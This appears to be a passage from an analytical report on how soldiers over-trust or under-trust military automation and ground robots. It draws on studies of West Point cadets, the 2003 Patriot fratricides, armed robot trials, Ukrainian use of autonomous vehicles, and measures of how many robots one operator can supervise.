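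### Cadets and military decisions

Future officers may be less prone to over-trust than civilians. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent.

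Those percentages understate the effect of bad advice because they include rounds in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Cadets are also a selected group and might have done better even before they arrived at West Point.

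The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this may not indicate widespread under-trust, because the figure seems to include rounds in which people were already right and had nothing to change. If it excluded those rounds, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice, although they got 77 percent right in practice.

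Claims about testing affected the cadets more than the civilians. The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. It would be if the description were true, but here too the description had no bearing on the accuracy of the advice. Soldiers who base their trust on test results need those results to be reported honestly.

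The study's largest gap for robotics is that it measured only whether people followed bad advice. Operators can also err by missing a robot's failure and doing nothing because no alarm sounded. A cadet who is good at questioning a recommendation in ten seconds may be no better than anyone else at noticing a wrong turn in the ninth hour of a drive.

Trust also depends on the kind of decision. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, found that participants often doubted a robot adviser's moral judgment. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant who had the robot adviser described following it blindly, but people rarely say that about themselves. Someone who doubts a computer's morals may also still trust it completely with other tasks, such as navigation.

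### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On March 22, 2003, a battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* states that the battery wrongly identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

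In the other accident, a false missile track and an order with an unintended effect led a battery to fire at a US Navy jet. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check before it fired. By Hawley's account, the order to bring the launchers to "ready" removed that safeguard. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, and its seeker picked up the jet instead.

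Hawley, who led the Army's study of what went wrong, describes both forms of over-trust. The Army used Patriot's automatic mode for a job it was not suited to. Engineers had adapted its control logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

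That changed after crews successfully used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army came home "very full of itself", in Hawley's words. There had been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accidents. The Army then shortened crews' training and staffed the system with less experienced people.

The crews also had trouble staying alert. After the accidents, the general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect this of anyone. He argues that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with a person at the controls.

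The over-trust was official policy more than a personal failing. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley writes that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he therefore thought it unfair that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the second accident. Telling individual operators to be more careful would not have solved the problem.

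Over-trust was also only one of several causes of the Tornado's loss. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The system that should have identified the jet as friendly had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the system seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally, and that the inquiry's key factors included the rules of engagement and Patriot's criteria for classifying targets. Even a skeptical Patriot crew might have fired, since they believed a missile was coming at them.

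In 1992, before the accident, Hawley warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode. A technical specialist on the investigation later told him that his paper from that year had predicted everything that happened.

After the second accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, which often takes too long to get when a ballistic missile is incoming. The Army now teaches crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

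Too little trust in a machine can be just as deadly as too much. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

### How far a missile battery resembles a ground robot

A Patriot battery and a supply robot have similar weaknesses in how people work with them. Both can run well for long periods while their operators have little to do, and both can gain a reputation for reliability in easy conditions, then fail in harder ones.

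Too much trust is generally less dangerous with a slow robot than with a Patriot missile battery. A Patriot crew may have only seconds to stop a wrong shot and can't undo a hit, while a slow robot can often stop and wait for help. An operator who looks at the screen only every five minutes would be useless at a missile battery but might catch most of a slow robot's mistakes.

One disadvantage of the robot is that its operator depends on a link that may carry a poor picture or none at all, whereas a Patriot crew sits near its equipment. If the robot carries a machine gun that can fire by itself, it also loses most of the advantage of its slow speed.

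## Measuring whether an operator relies on a robot too much or too little

An operator who never lets the driving software steer may distrust it, or may drive better by hand. To tell which, an army needs to know what the operator believes about the robot, what they do with it, and how the alternative would have turned out.

### What questionnaires miss

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In a review of robot studies, *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5 percent of the papers used questions the researchers wrote themselves, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?" Another 20.6 percent used a validated scale, and 23.5 percent combined questionnaires with measurements of behavior.

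People's answers about how much they trust automation are a poor guide to how much they use it. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on trust and dependence and found that the average correlation between them across people was "quite low", so someone who trusts automation more than a colleague does will not necessarily use it more.

Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes several experiments in which people's ratings of a system did not match their behavior. A household robot's mistakes lowered people's ratings of it but did not seem to affect whether they cooperated with it on other tasks. In a flight experiment, the reliability of the pilots' data affected the outcome but had no measurable effect on their stated trust in the system. Israelsen concludes that designers should try to calibrate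 how people use a machine, because trust can't be measured objectively.

An army that records only operators' behavior can't tell an operator who overrates a robot from one who is too busy to take over.

Reliance also depends on the task and the person. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) lists trust, the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the person's experience with the automation as influences when the automation is always present. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* adds perceived risk. Habit may also matter. In an experiment that Israelsen recounts, 34 professional pilots tended to use an automated aid more than 30 students did, although both groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed.

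### Reliance as a choice between expected losses

The expected loss of a choice is the probability that it fails multiplied by the loss from failure, plus any loss from making the choice itself. Suppose a robot reaches a washed-out stretch of track. Its software gets it through 70 percent of the time, and a failure causes a loss of 10, in units that combine damage, delay and lost cargo. Leaving the software in control therefore has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3.

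Taking over uses time and attention equivalent to a loss of 2, and the operator succeeds 95 percent of the time. The expected loss is 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5, compared with 3 for leaving the software in control, so the operator should take over. An operator who believes that the software succeeds 90 percent of the time expects to lose only 1 by leaving it in control. If they do so, they lose an average of 0.5 more per decision than if they had taken over.

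In general, the operator should take over when

(operator's success rate − software's success rate) × cost of failure > cost of taking over

Here the left side is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and the right side is 2. The best choice can change even if the robot and the operator's opinion of it stay the same. In every row below, the software succeeds 70 percent of the time and the operator knows it.

| Situation | Loss if the software drives | Loss if the operator takes over | Better choice |
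|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 2.5 | Take over |
| Operator is busy, so taking over costs 4 | 3 | 4.5 | Leave it |
| Poor video, so the operator succeeds 80% of the time | 3 | 4 | Leave it |
| Cheap load, so failure costs 5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | Leave it |
| Casualty on board, so failure costs 50 | 15 | 4.5 | Take over |

A trust questionnaire could give the same score in all five situations. The score would not show whether the operator had chosen well, because three of the four numbers in the rule are unrelated to the robot's ability.

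Trust still matters when a wrong belief changes the choice. In the original example, the two choices are equally good when the software succeeds 75 percent of the time.

### The cost of too little trust

If the software succeeds 90 percent of the time but the operator believes it succeeds only 70 percent of the time, they take over and lose an average of 2.5 per decision when they could have lost 1. This mistake adds 1.5 to the average loss, three times as much as the over-trusting operator's mistake. Under-trust causes the larger loss in this example because the software's actual success rate of 90 percent is much further from the break-even point of 75 percent than the actual rate of 70 percent in the over-trust case.

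Losses from under-trust are harder to see than losses from over-trust. Someone has to explain a robot destroyed through over-trust, but when an operator steers for an hour that the software could have handled, the load still arrives and nobody records the wasted attention. On the Lava regiment's run, the crew could watch for mines and drones because they were not steering. RAND notes that remotely operated robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, so a unit that never uses its driving software gives up some of the benefit of buying the robot.

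Under-trust can also last longer than over-trust. An operator who wrongly relies on a robot that succeeds 70 percent of the time will see it fail, if they are watching, and may change their mind, but one who always takes over never sees what the robot would have done. One remedy is to let the software drive 20 similar stretches where a failure would do little harm. A robot that succeeds on 90 percent of stretches would get through at least 18 of them about two-thirds of the time, while a 70 percent robot would do so less than 4 percent of the time.

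Commanders can also trust robots too little, and their decisions affect whole units. Washington Monthly (2026) reports that many Ukrainian commanders mistrusted ground robots, that adoption was slow, and that commanders were much harder to persuade to use robots for combat than for logistics. If a commander refuses to send a robot with supplies, a soldier may have to carry them under fire, which is far worse than taking up an operator's attention. But early robots broke down often, so some of that mistrust may have been justified.

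### Taking over in the wrong places

Researchers often call reliance on AI appropriate when a person accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition leads to contradictions. A person who does better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, seems to rely on it too little. Yet when researchers apply this definition to such results, they trace most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

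Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. A person over-relies if that probability is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower. This comparison avoids blaming someone for a sensible choice that turned out badly.

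The framework also distinguishes reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The framework is about advice, but the same distinction applies to driving.

Suppose a route has six stretches of gravel, where the software succeeds 95 percent of the time, and four fords, where it succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the penalty for a failure is 10, the average penalty for leaving the software in control is 0.5 on each stretch of gravel and 6 at each ford. The penalty for taking over is 2.5 in either place, as before.

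| Where the operator takes over | Total expected loss |
|---|---|
| All four fords | 13 |
| Two fords | 20 |
| Two fords and two stretches of gravel | 24 |
| Everywhere | 25 |
| Nowhere | 27 |

The best operator takes over at all four fords and loses 13. An operator who takes over at only two of the fords loses 7 more, all of it reliance loss. A third operator, who takes over at two fords and on two stretches of gravel, makes the ideal number of takeovers but loses 11 more than the best operator, all of it discrimination loss. A unit that only counted takeovers would rate the third operator as perfect, although they do barely better than someone who steers the whole way.

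That operator needs to learn which terrain the robot handles badly. Telling them to trust it more or less overall would not fix this problem, which Lee and See call poor resolution.

Guo and colleagues measure both losses by how much worse they make the outcome, because a wrong choice matters little when the alternatives are nearly equal. Their method requires knowing what the person would have decided without the AI, so it suits experiments in which people answer before they see the AI's advice. Driving is harder to study, because once an operator takes over at a river crossing, nobody can observe how the software would have handled it.

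### The MITPAS experiment

The US Army funded an early attempt to measure reliance on a military ground robot. *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (Freedy, De Visser and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulator that the researchers built for teams of people and robots and tested with an armed UGV. Most of the researchers worked for Perceptronics Solutions, which developed the system, and one worked for the Army.

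Twelve people aged 18 to 25 took part. Most had several years of gaming experience, and the paper does not describe them as soldiers. After about 90 minutes of training, each participant controlled the UGV in 15 trials, five at each of three levels of UGV competence at hitting targets. The order of the levels varied between participants.

The UGV belonged to a reconnaissance platoon that had to make a route safe by killing six attackers. It could choose targets and fire by itself while participants followed its progress on a map, a camera view and a status display. They could also select a target for it, turn it toward an enemy or drive it closer, which made its fire more accurate. The researchers told participants to override the robot only if they thought this would shorten the mission.

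Missions took longer with less competent robots, especially on the first trial with the worst one, which nearly always missed unless the participant stepped in. Over the five trials, participants learned to drive it closer to the enemy, and mission time and their workload fell. They hardly improved with the robot of medium competence. Freedy and colleagues suggest that people adapt better to a robot whose weakness is obvious than to one whose weakness is harder to see.

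Participants who started with the worst robot drove the medium and best robots farther by hand than those who started with the best robot did. The researchers conclude that early experience of a poor robot makes people insensitive to later improvement, and they recommend training operators on a robot similar to the one they will use.

This may be under-trust, or it may be habit. People who began with the worst robot had learned that driving closer worked, and they may have kept doing it whatever they thought of the new robot. The paper does not report whether their extra driving made missions longer. If it did not, they lost nothing by relying less on the better robots.

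Participants rated their trust after each trial. Ratings stayed at about 85 out of 100 for the medium robot and about 90 for the best, while ratings for the worst robot rose from 58 to 78, although its performance had not improved. Freedy and colleagues suggest that once operators know a robot will make mistakes, they trust it to behave as they expect. If so, a high rating can reflect confidence that the robot is predictable as well as confidence that it will do the job, and an army choosing a robot would want to distinguish between the two.

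Another result fits that explanation badly. During the trials, the researchers asked participants to predict what would happen next, including whether the robot would kill more enemies in the next minute. Participants were right about 85 percent of the time with the medium and best robots but only about 60 percent with the worst. Perhaps their ratings reflected how well they and the robot did together, which had improved.

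The sample is very small. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, only four people started with each robot, so the finding about first impressions could depend on one or two unusual players. Some of the statistics also appear to be wrong, because the paper reports statistically significant results for mission time, workload and trust that would not be significant with the degrees of freedom it gives. This is probably a misprint, but it is another reason to treat the findings as tentative.

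### Relative expected loss

Freedy and colleagues also proposed a measure of trust that does not require asking anyone. They call it relative expected loss (REL):

REL = (P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + PₙCₙ) / K

For each of n trials, P is the chance that the robot fails if left in control and C is the severity of that failure. K is the number of times the operator overrode the robot. A high score suggests over-trust, because the operator rarely overrode the robot even though the risk was high, and a low score suggests under-trust.

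For example, if a robot has a 30 percent chance of failing in each of ten trials and each failure causes a loss of 10, the total expected loss is 30. An operator who overrides it 30 times has an REL of 1, and one who overrides it three times has an REL of 10. If the robot fails a tenth as often, three overrides give an REL of 1, so the measure accounts for better robots needing less intervention.

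The formula does not establish which score is right. It leaves out what the operator loses by taking over and the operator's own chance of success. These two factors made leaving the software in control the better choice for the busy operator and the one with poor video. The formula also gives no score for an operator who never intervenes, who is perhaps the most important person to identify. Freedy and colleagues would set the standard by having an expert use the same system and scoring others by how far they are from the expert. This works only if the expert's trust is well calibrated.

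They tried the measure on one person, who controlled robots of widely varying competence. When they plotted expected loss against overrides, the trials fell into three groups, which they labeled over-trust, under-trust and proper trust. They did no statistical analysis and presented the groups as ideas for later testing. Since one person produced all three, it may be better to apply the labels to decisions than to people. An instructor could then show operators the trials in which they stepped in too late or for no reason.

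### Soldiers with armed robots at Fort Carson

In 2020 the Army tested armed robotic combat vehicles with a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) measured the crews' performance and trust for the Army Research Laboratory and reported the results in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. Eight soldiers served as the robots' operators and gunners, controlling them from inside modified armored vehicles that four other soldiers crewed.

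Four robot crews fired live ammunition on a course that the Army uses for crewed vehicles. They reached the passing score of 70 out of 100 in 23 of 28 scored engagements. One inexperienced crew accounted for four of the five failures because it was slow to find and hit its targets.

The soldiers trusted the robots much less than these scores might suggest. They rated their agreement with statements about the robots from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

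| Statement about | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safety | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The operators were also the most doubtful about the cameras and other systems meant to show them their surroundings. They rated their trust in these at 26 out of 100, while the other crew members' averages ranged from 43 to 52.

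The soldiers' behavior matched the ratings. Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. In discussions afterward, soldiers raised concerns about safety and reliability, and some may have found it hard to see why a system had failed.

Brewer and colleagues did not compare the same tasks with and without the automation, so their results can't establish whether the soldiers relied on it too little. The crews shot well with robots they considered untrustworthy, which could be a sign of under-trust, but soldiers who do the work by hand can score well even if the automation is poor. The robots were at an early stage of development and had technical problems. Their speed in autonomous mode was also limited, partly for safety, so a soldier who trusted the software completely might still have driven by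 hand to arrive sooner.

Another weakness of questionnaires is that crewmates may influence each other's answers. Gunners gave the robots' autonomous driving a poor rating although they had not used it, and the researchers suspect that the operators' opinions influenced them. A low rating may therefore reflect a crewmate's bad experience, and asking more members of the same crew would not provide independent evidence.

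Brewer and colleagues also looked for signs of good teamwork in what the crews said to each other. In transcripts of four gunnery runs, words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up about 6 to 8 percent of the crews' speech in most runs but only about 4 percent in the lowest-scoring one. Measuring speech this way would not interrupt a crew during a mission, but four runs are too few to show that it works.

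### Forterra's vehicles in Ukraine

A much larger group of operators has had the choice between software and manual driving in combat. Forterra (2026), a US company, announced in July that it had sent 105 Lancers, all-terrain vehicles fitted with its self-driving system, to Ukraine under a US government program. By the company's count, the vehicles had completed more than 1,100 missions, including 52 casualty evacuations, and traveled more than 2,500 miles. Forterra did not state in the announcement how much of that distance the software drove.

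The US-built autonomous ATVs used in Ukraine probably did only a small share of their own driving near the front. Ukrainian soldiers have mainly teleoperated them in combat zones, according to The Next Web's *Over 100 US-built autonomous ATVs have been fighting in Ukraine* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch interview with one of the soldiers. The soldier said operators need to respond to enemy threats as they appear, "which the autonomy doesn't know how to do yet".

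The same soldier called the Lancer the most important UGV in Ukraine for logistics and wanted more of them. If asked a general question about trust, the soldier would probably have given the Lancer a high score, despite rarely letting its software drive under threat. The soldier seems to trust the vehicle to carry supplies but distrust its software's response to the enemy, and a well-calibrated operator should make this kind of distinction.

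By the expected-loss rule, driving by hand near the enemy looks sensible. The operator has a clear advantage over the software if it can't recognize an ambush. Losing a vehicle is expensive, and the soldier said the losses so far had "hurt". Taking over is also fairly easy, because the average mission covered only about 2.3 miles (3.7 kilometers) and the vehicles had Starlink antennas.

The argument is weaker for stretches where the enemy is unlikely to appear. If the software can follow a quiet track as well as a person, steering there only uses the operator's attention. Operators could also let the software drive while they watch for threats, and take over when they see one. Whether that is better depends on how quickly they can take control, since they may have only seconds to respond to a drone.

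People are not necessarily better at every part of the job, either. The Next Web reports that some Lancers were lost in combat, particularly after getting stuck in deep mud. If soldiers did most of the driving, they were probably driving when at least some of those Lancers were lost. Software that assessed mud more accurately than a tired person looking through a camera could be worth using even if it had no information about the enemy.

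Operators still drive most ground robots in Ukraine remotely, so the practice is unlikely to reflect a special distrust of Forterra. The Lancers also account for only a small share of ground robot missions in the war. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. At that rate, they would match Forterra's nine-month total in less than two days.

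### Data that would separate under-trust from sound judgment

The most useful record would divide each mission into stretches and list, for each one, whether a person or the software drove, what happened, how long it took and why any takeover occurred. Forterra's mission total is no substitute because it counts a successful delivery the same whether the software drove the whole way or none of it.

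A unit would also need to know what its operators believed about the software. Before each stretch, it could ask them, "Out of ten runs like this one, how many would the software finish?" The answer is a prediction that the unit can check, unlike a rating of trust from 1 to 7. The table applies this to the original example, in which the operator should take over if the software succeeds less than 75 percent of the time.

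| Operator's estimate | Software's real success rate | What the operator does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Takes over | Sound judgment |
| 70% | 90% | Takes over | Under-trust |
| 90% | 90% | Takes over | Habit or orders |
| 90% | 70% | Leaves it | Over-trust |
| 70% | 70% | Leaves it | Distraction, or a higher cost of taking over |

The software's real success rate is the hardest figure to measure, because operators may let it drive only the easy stretches. Randomly assigning each stretch to the operator or the software would solve this, but a unit could do so only where a failure would do little harm and an enemy is unlikely to appear. The unit could test the software's response to an ambush in exercises, without risking vehicles.

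The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. If the software succeeds 70 percent of the time and people succeed 95 percent of the time, roughly 35 runs with each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. If the rates are 90 and 95 percent, it would take about 430 runs with each. If a failure counts as a loss of 10 and taking over counts as a loss of 2, the smaller gap would not justify taking over, so a unit could stop the test long before measuring the difference precisely.

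## One operator supervising several robots

A robot that drives itself for long stretches leaves its operator time to supervise other robots. How many robots one operator can handle depends on how often they need help and how long each intervention takes.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple way to estimate the number. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long one episode of help takes, including the time the operator spends thinking. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can handle:

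fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot runs for 10 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 2 minutes. After helping one robot, the operator has 10 minutes before that robot needs help again, which is enough to help five others, so the estimate is 6 robots. On a harder mission, the robots might run for only 4 minutes and take 3 minutes to help. The estimate then falls to 2.3, or about 2 robots. Difficult ground can reduce fan-out this sharply because robots both get stuck more often and take longer to free.

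A teleoperated robot has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1. Most ground robots in Ukraine still operate this way. Better driving software can raise fan-out. In the Texas trials by Viswanath and colleagues, with the robot at top speed, the long-range planner raised the driving time between interventions from just over a minute to about seven minutes. If each intervention took 2 minutes, fan-out would rise from about 1.6 to 4.7.

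The share of a route that the software drives is a poor substitute for neglect time, because supervising a robot takes attention even when nobody is steering. On the Lava regiment's supply run, the operator drove 7 percent of the distance, but someone also had to watch the robot's progress and be ready to take over. One person could have handled about 14 such robots only if the operator had been free whenever the software was driving.

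A higher fan-out does not always mean more work done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. If the robots in the first example drove at half speed, their neglect time would double to 20 minutes and fan-out would rise to 11. Ten robots at half speed cover no more ground than five at full speed, and each spends twice as long within reach of enemy drones.

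Trust also affects neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich note that people who don't trust a robot intervene much sooner. An operator who checks on each robot after 4 minutes, when it could have run for 10, can handle three robots instead of six. If the operator trusts the robots too much and expects 10 minutes of good driving when they manage only 4, several may be stuck or lost before anyone looks at them.

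### Waiting for help

The fan-out formula is exact only if no two robots need help at the same time. In the first example, each robot needs help a sixth of the time. While the operator is helping one, the chance that at least one of the other five also needs help is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60 percent.

This figure is too low because it does not account for queues. A robot that has to wait still needs help, which makes it more likely that two or more robots will need help at once. A standard queueing model accounts for this. It assumes that the operator helps one robot at a time and that neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages of 10 and 2 minutes.

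| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts | Robots working on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.3 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes | 4.6 |

With six robots, the chance that another robot is waiting while the operator helps one rises from 60 to 72 percent. On average only four robots are working, although the simple formula implies five. Adding two more robots gains little and nearly doubles the wait.

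The operator may also perform worse when busy. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the operator in the example should have four robots, since a fifth would push them just over the limit.

Suppose the mission becomes harder, so that neglect time is 4 minutes and interaction time is 3 minutes. If the unit keeps six robots, each robot waits an average of 11 minutes for help, and on average only 1.3 robots are working at any time. Two robots would achieve almost as much, with an average of about one working.

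The model still assumes that the robots fail independently. Jamming, a snowstorm or a software fault could stop all six at once. If the operator then needed 2 minutes to help each robot, the last would wait 10 minutes, and the operator could attend to nothing else. A unit that plans for average demand will have too few operators when several robots fail together.

### Failing to notice that a robot needs help

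Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the fan-out formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With the original figures, an average wait of 3 minutes would reduce the estimate from six robots to three. The waiting time depends on how many robots the operator has, so it has to be measured with a realistic number. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone can control.

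They distinguished three kinds of waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue behind another one, wait while the operator works out what to do with it, or wait because the operator has not realized that it needs help. Their formula counts the time spent working out what to do as part of interaction time.

To measure these delays, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated uncrewed aircraft on an attack mission. Nine were serving officers or officer cadets, and none had operated such aircraft in service. After at least 90 minutes of training, each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each person used one of four versions of the software, with three people per version. The first listed the schedule in a table and the second displayed it as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and recommended changes. In the fourth,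 the computer armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting happened because otherwise idle operators did not attend to a problem. This accounted for an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds while operators worked on a solution. In the busier sessions, including waiting time lowered the estimated number of aircraft per operator by 36 to 67 percent, with the smallest drop for the most automated software. The same reductions would lower an estimate of six robots to between two and four.

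Operators who received recommendations had particular trouble in the busier sessions. They fixated on improving the future schedule and neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention. Advice about one problem can therefore distract an operator from another.

The result suggests that a clear signal from a stuck robot could help more than a faster way to free it. But the researchers inferred from operators' inactivity at the controls that they were unaware of a problem. An operator who had noticed the problem and was thinking about it before clicking would also have been inactive. The comparison between versions is also weak because only three people used each one.

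Limits varied widely in other simulations. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which one operator controlled between one and 12 aircraft, or between one and eight ground vehicles. This range is unsurprising because the studies gave operators different levels of automation. A limit measured with one robot on one task is weak evidence of the limit for a different robot or task.

### Commanding a group

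An operator can direct far more robots by giving orders to groups instead of individual robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains this by how the operator's work grows with the number of robots. If each robot needs its own orders, twice as many robots require twice as much work. The work can grow even faster if the operator has to coordinate the robots closely. For example, someone using two robots to push a box has to switch repeatedly between them to keep it straight. But if software can divide a single order among the robots, the work may hardly grow at all.

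Taranta and colleagues at Northrop Grumman developed a system that allowed one operator to supervise several robots. It was part of OFFSET, a DARPA program on using swarms of small robots in cities. The operator sketched areas and routes on a map and chose what the robots should do there. Software assigned the robots and planned their movements. In one mission, the operator deployed every available robot with nine orders and 14 sketched areas, routes and other markings.

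An operator can start a whole group of robots with one order but has to rescue robots individually, for example when one is stuck in a ditch. Suppose 100 robots each run for 100 minutes between problems, and each problem takes 2 minutes to fix. The robots would then need 200 minutes of individual help every 100 minutes. By the fan-out formula, one person could look after only 51 of them.

A unit can get around this limit by having someone else rescue robots that fail or by abandoning them. Abandoning a few drones may be acceptable in a search, where others can cover the same streets. It is much worse when each robot carries supplies for a different position, and unacceptable when a robot is carrying a casualty.

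### The OFFSET experiments

OFFSET's final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. Robots searched for printed tags that stood for enemies, explosives and intelligence. Some tags had a radio device that could disable nearby robots, which then had to return so someone could reactivate them.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the commanders of a second team, led by Raytheon BBN. Two commanders took turns directing small ground robots and drones through a virtual-reality headset, with no direct view of the robots. They launched parts of a plan written beforehand and gave further orders, such as to search the outside of a building. Software could choose which robots to send.

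Adams and colleagues estimated each commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Over 12 shifts, they classified 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3 percent, as overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. They conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds.

The conclusion is reasonable for this kind of task, but some of the robots were simulated. Rain moved four of the 12 shifts into a hotel conference room, where all the robots were simulated. On one shift described in detail, the team had 91 physical robots and later added 30 simulated ones. The commander deployed 103 different robots over the shift, but not all at once. Simulated robots could not block each other's way, so they needed less help than real ones. One operator on Northrop Grumman's team controlled 174 physical robots, 84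 in the air and 90 on the ground, which is stronger evidence of how many robots one person can control.

The workload figures are also uncertain. The researchers could not measure visual workload with the headset on, so they substituted an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Stress probably raised some estimates by increasing the commanders' heart rates. Both commanders had helped develop the system and worked on the project since 2017, so a newly trained soldier might have found the job much harder.

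The longest overload happened during a shift when the wireless network kept failing while the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated robots. It had little to do with the size of the swarm. Each network restart meant restarting every vehicle, and the fan-out formula leaves out shared failures of this kind. During another network problem, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and one commander described the team as "flying blind."

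Dealing with individual robots also strained the commanders. When they could not rely on the software to choose robots, they had to check each one and put a group together by hand. One said this left them "stuck in the mud", unable to think about the wider mission. On one shift, a commander had to pick out the simulated drones from a mix of simulated and real ones, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew.

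Commanders could also add to their workload by intervening early. When many robots set off together, they often blocked each other, and the commander usually gave them time to clear the congestion themselves. While important visitors were watching, the commander intervened sooner to spread the robots across the town. About 16 percent of workload estimates were in the overload range during the visit, compared with 5 percent afterward. The commander was also under more stress and launching more robots during the visit, so early intervention explains only part of the difference.

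In the final shift, two commanders divided the area between them. The researchers measured one commander's workload and found that this commander was never overloaded, even though the team had 140 physical robots in the launch area, its largest number. The other commander felt busier than usual, partly because the two had to discuss orders that might conflict. A second operator therefore helps, but adds some coordination work.

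Neither team demonstrated that one person could run a whole urban assault. Northrop Grumman's ground robots could not locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so its team mostly carried out the first phase, reconnaissance. Taranta and colleagues report that robots were sometimes idle because hardware errors and insufficient automation kept the operator from giving them useful work.

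### The people behind the operator

The number of robots per operator can leave out most of the people involved. Northrop Grumman's operator worked with a commander who made the plan, an engineer who monitored the robots and the network, and an officer in charge of field operations. Another eight or nine people placed, repaired and recovered robots or watched for safety problems, and a network supplier sent an engineer. That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 robots, or about one person for every 13 robots.

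The operator could also ask the engineer to command individual robots or investigate faults. This division of work helps explain how one person could direct so many. If the operator had handled every rescue, at 2 minutes each, each robot would have needed to run for nearly six hours between problems, whereas the batteries in the other team's drones lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

| Trial | Robots | People |
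|---|---|---|
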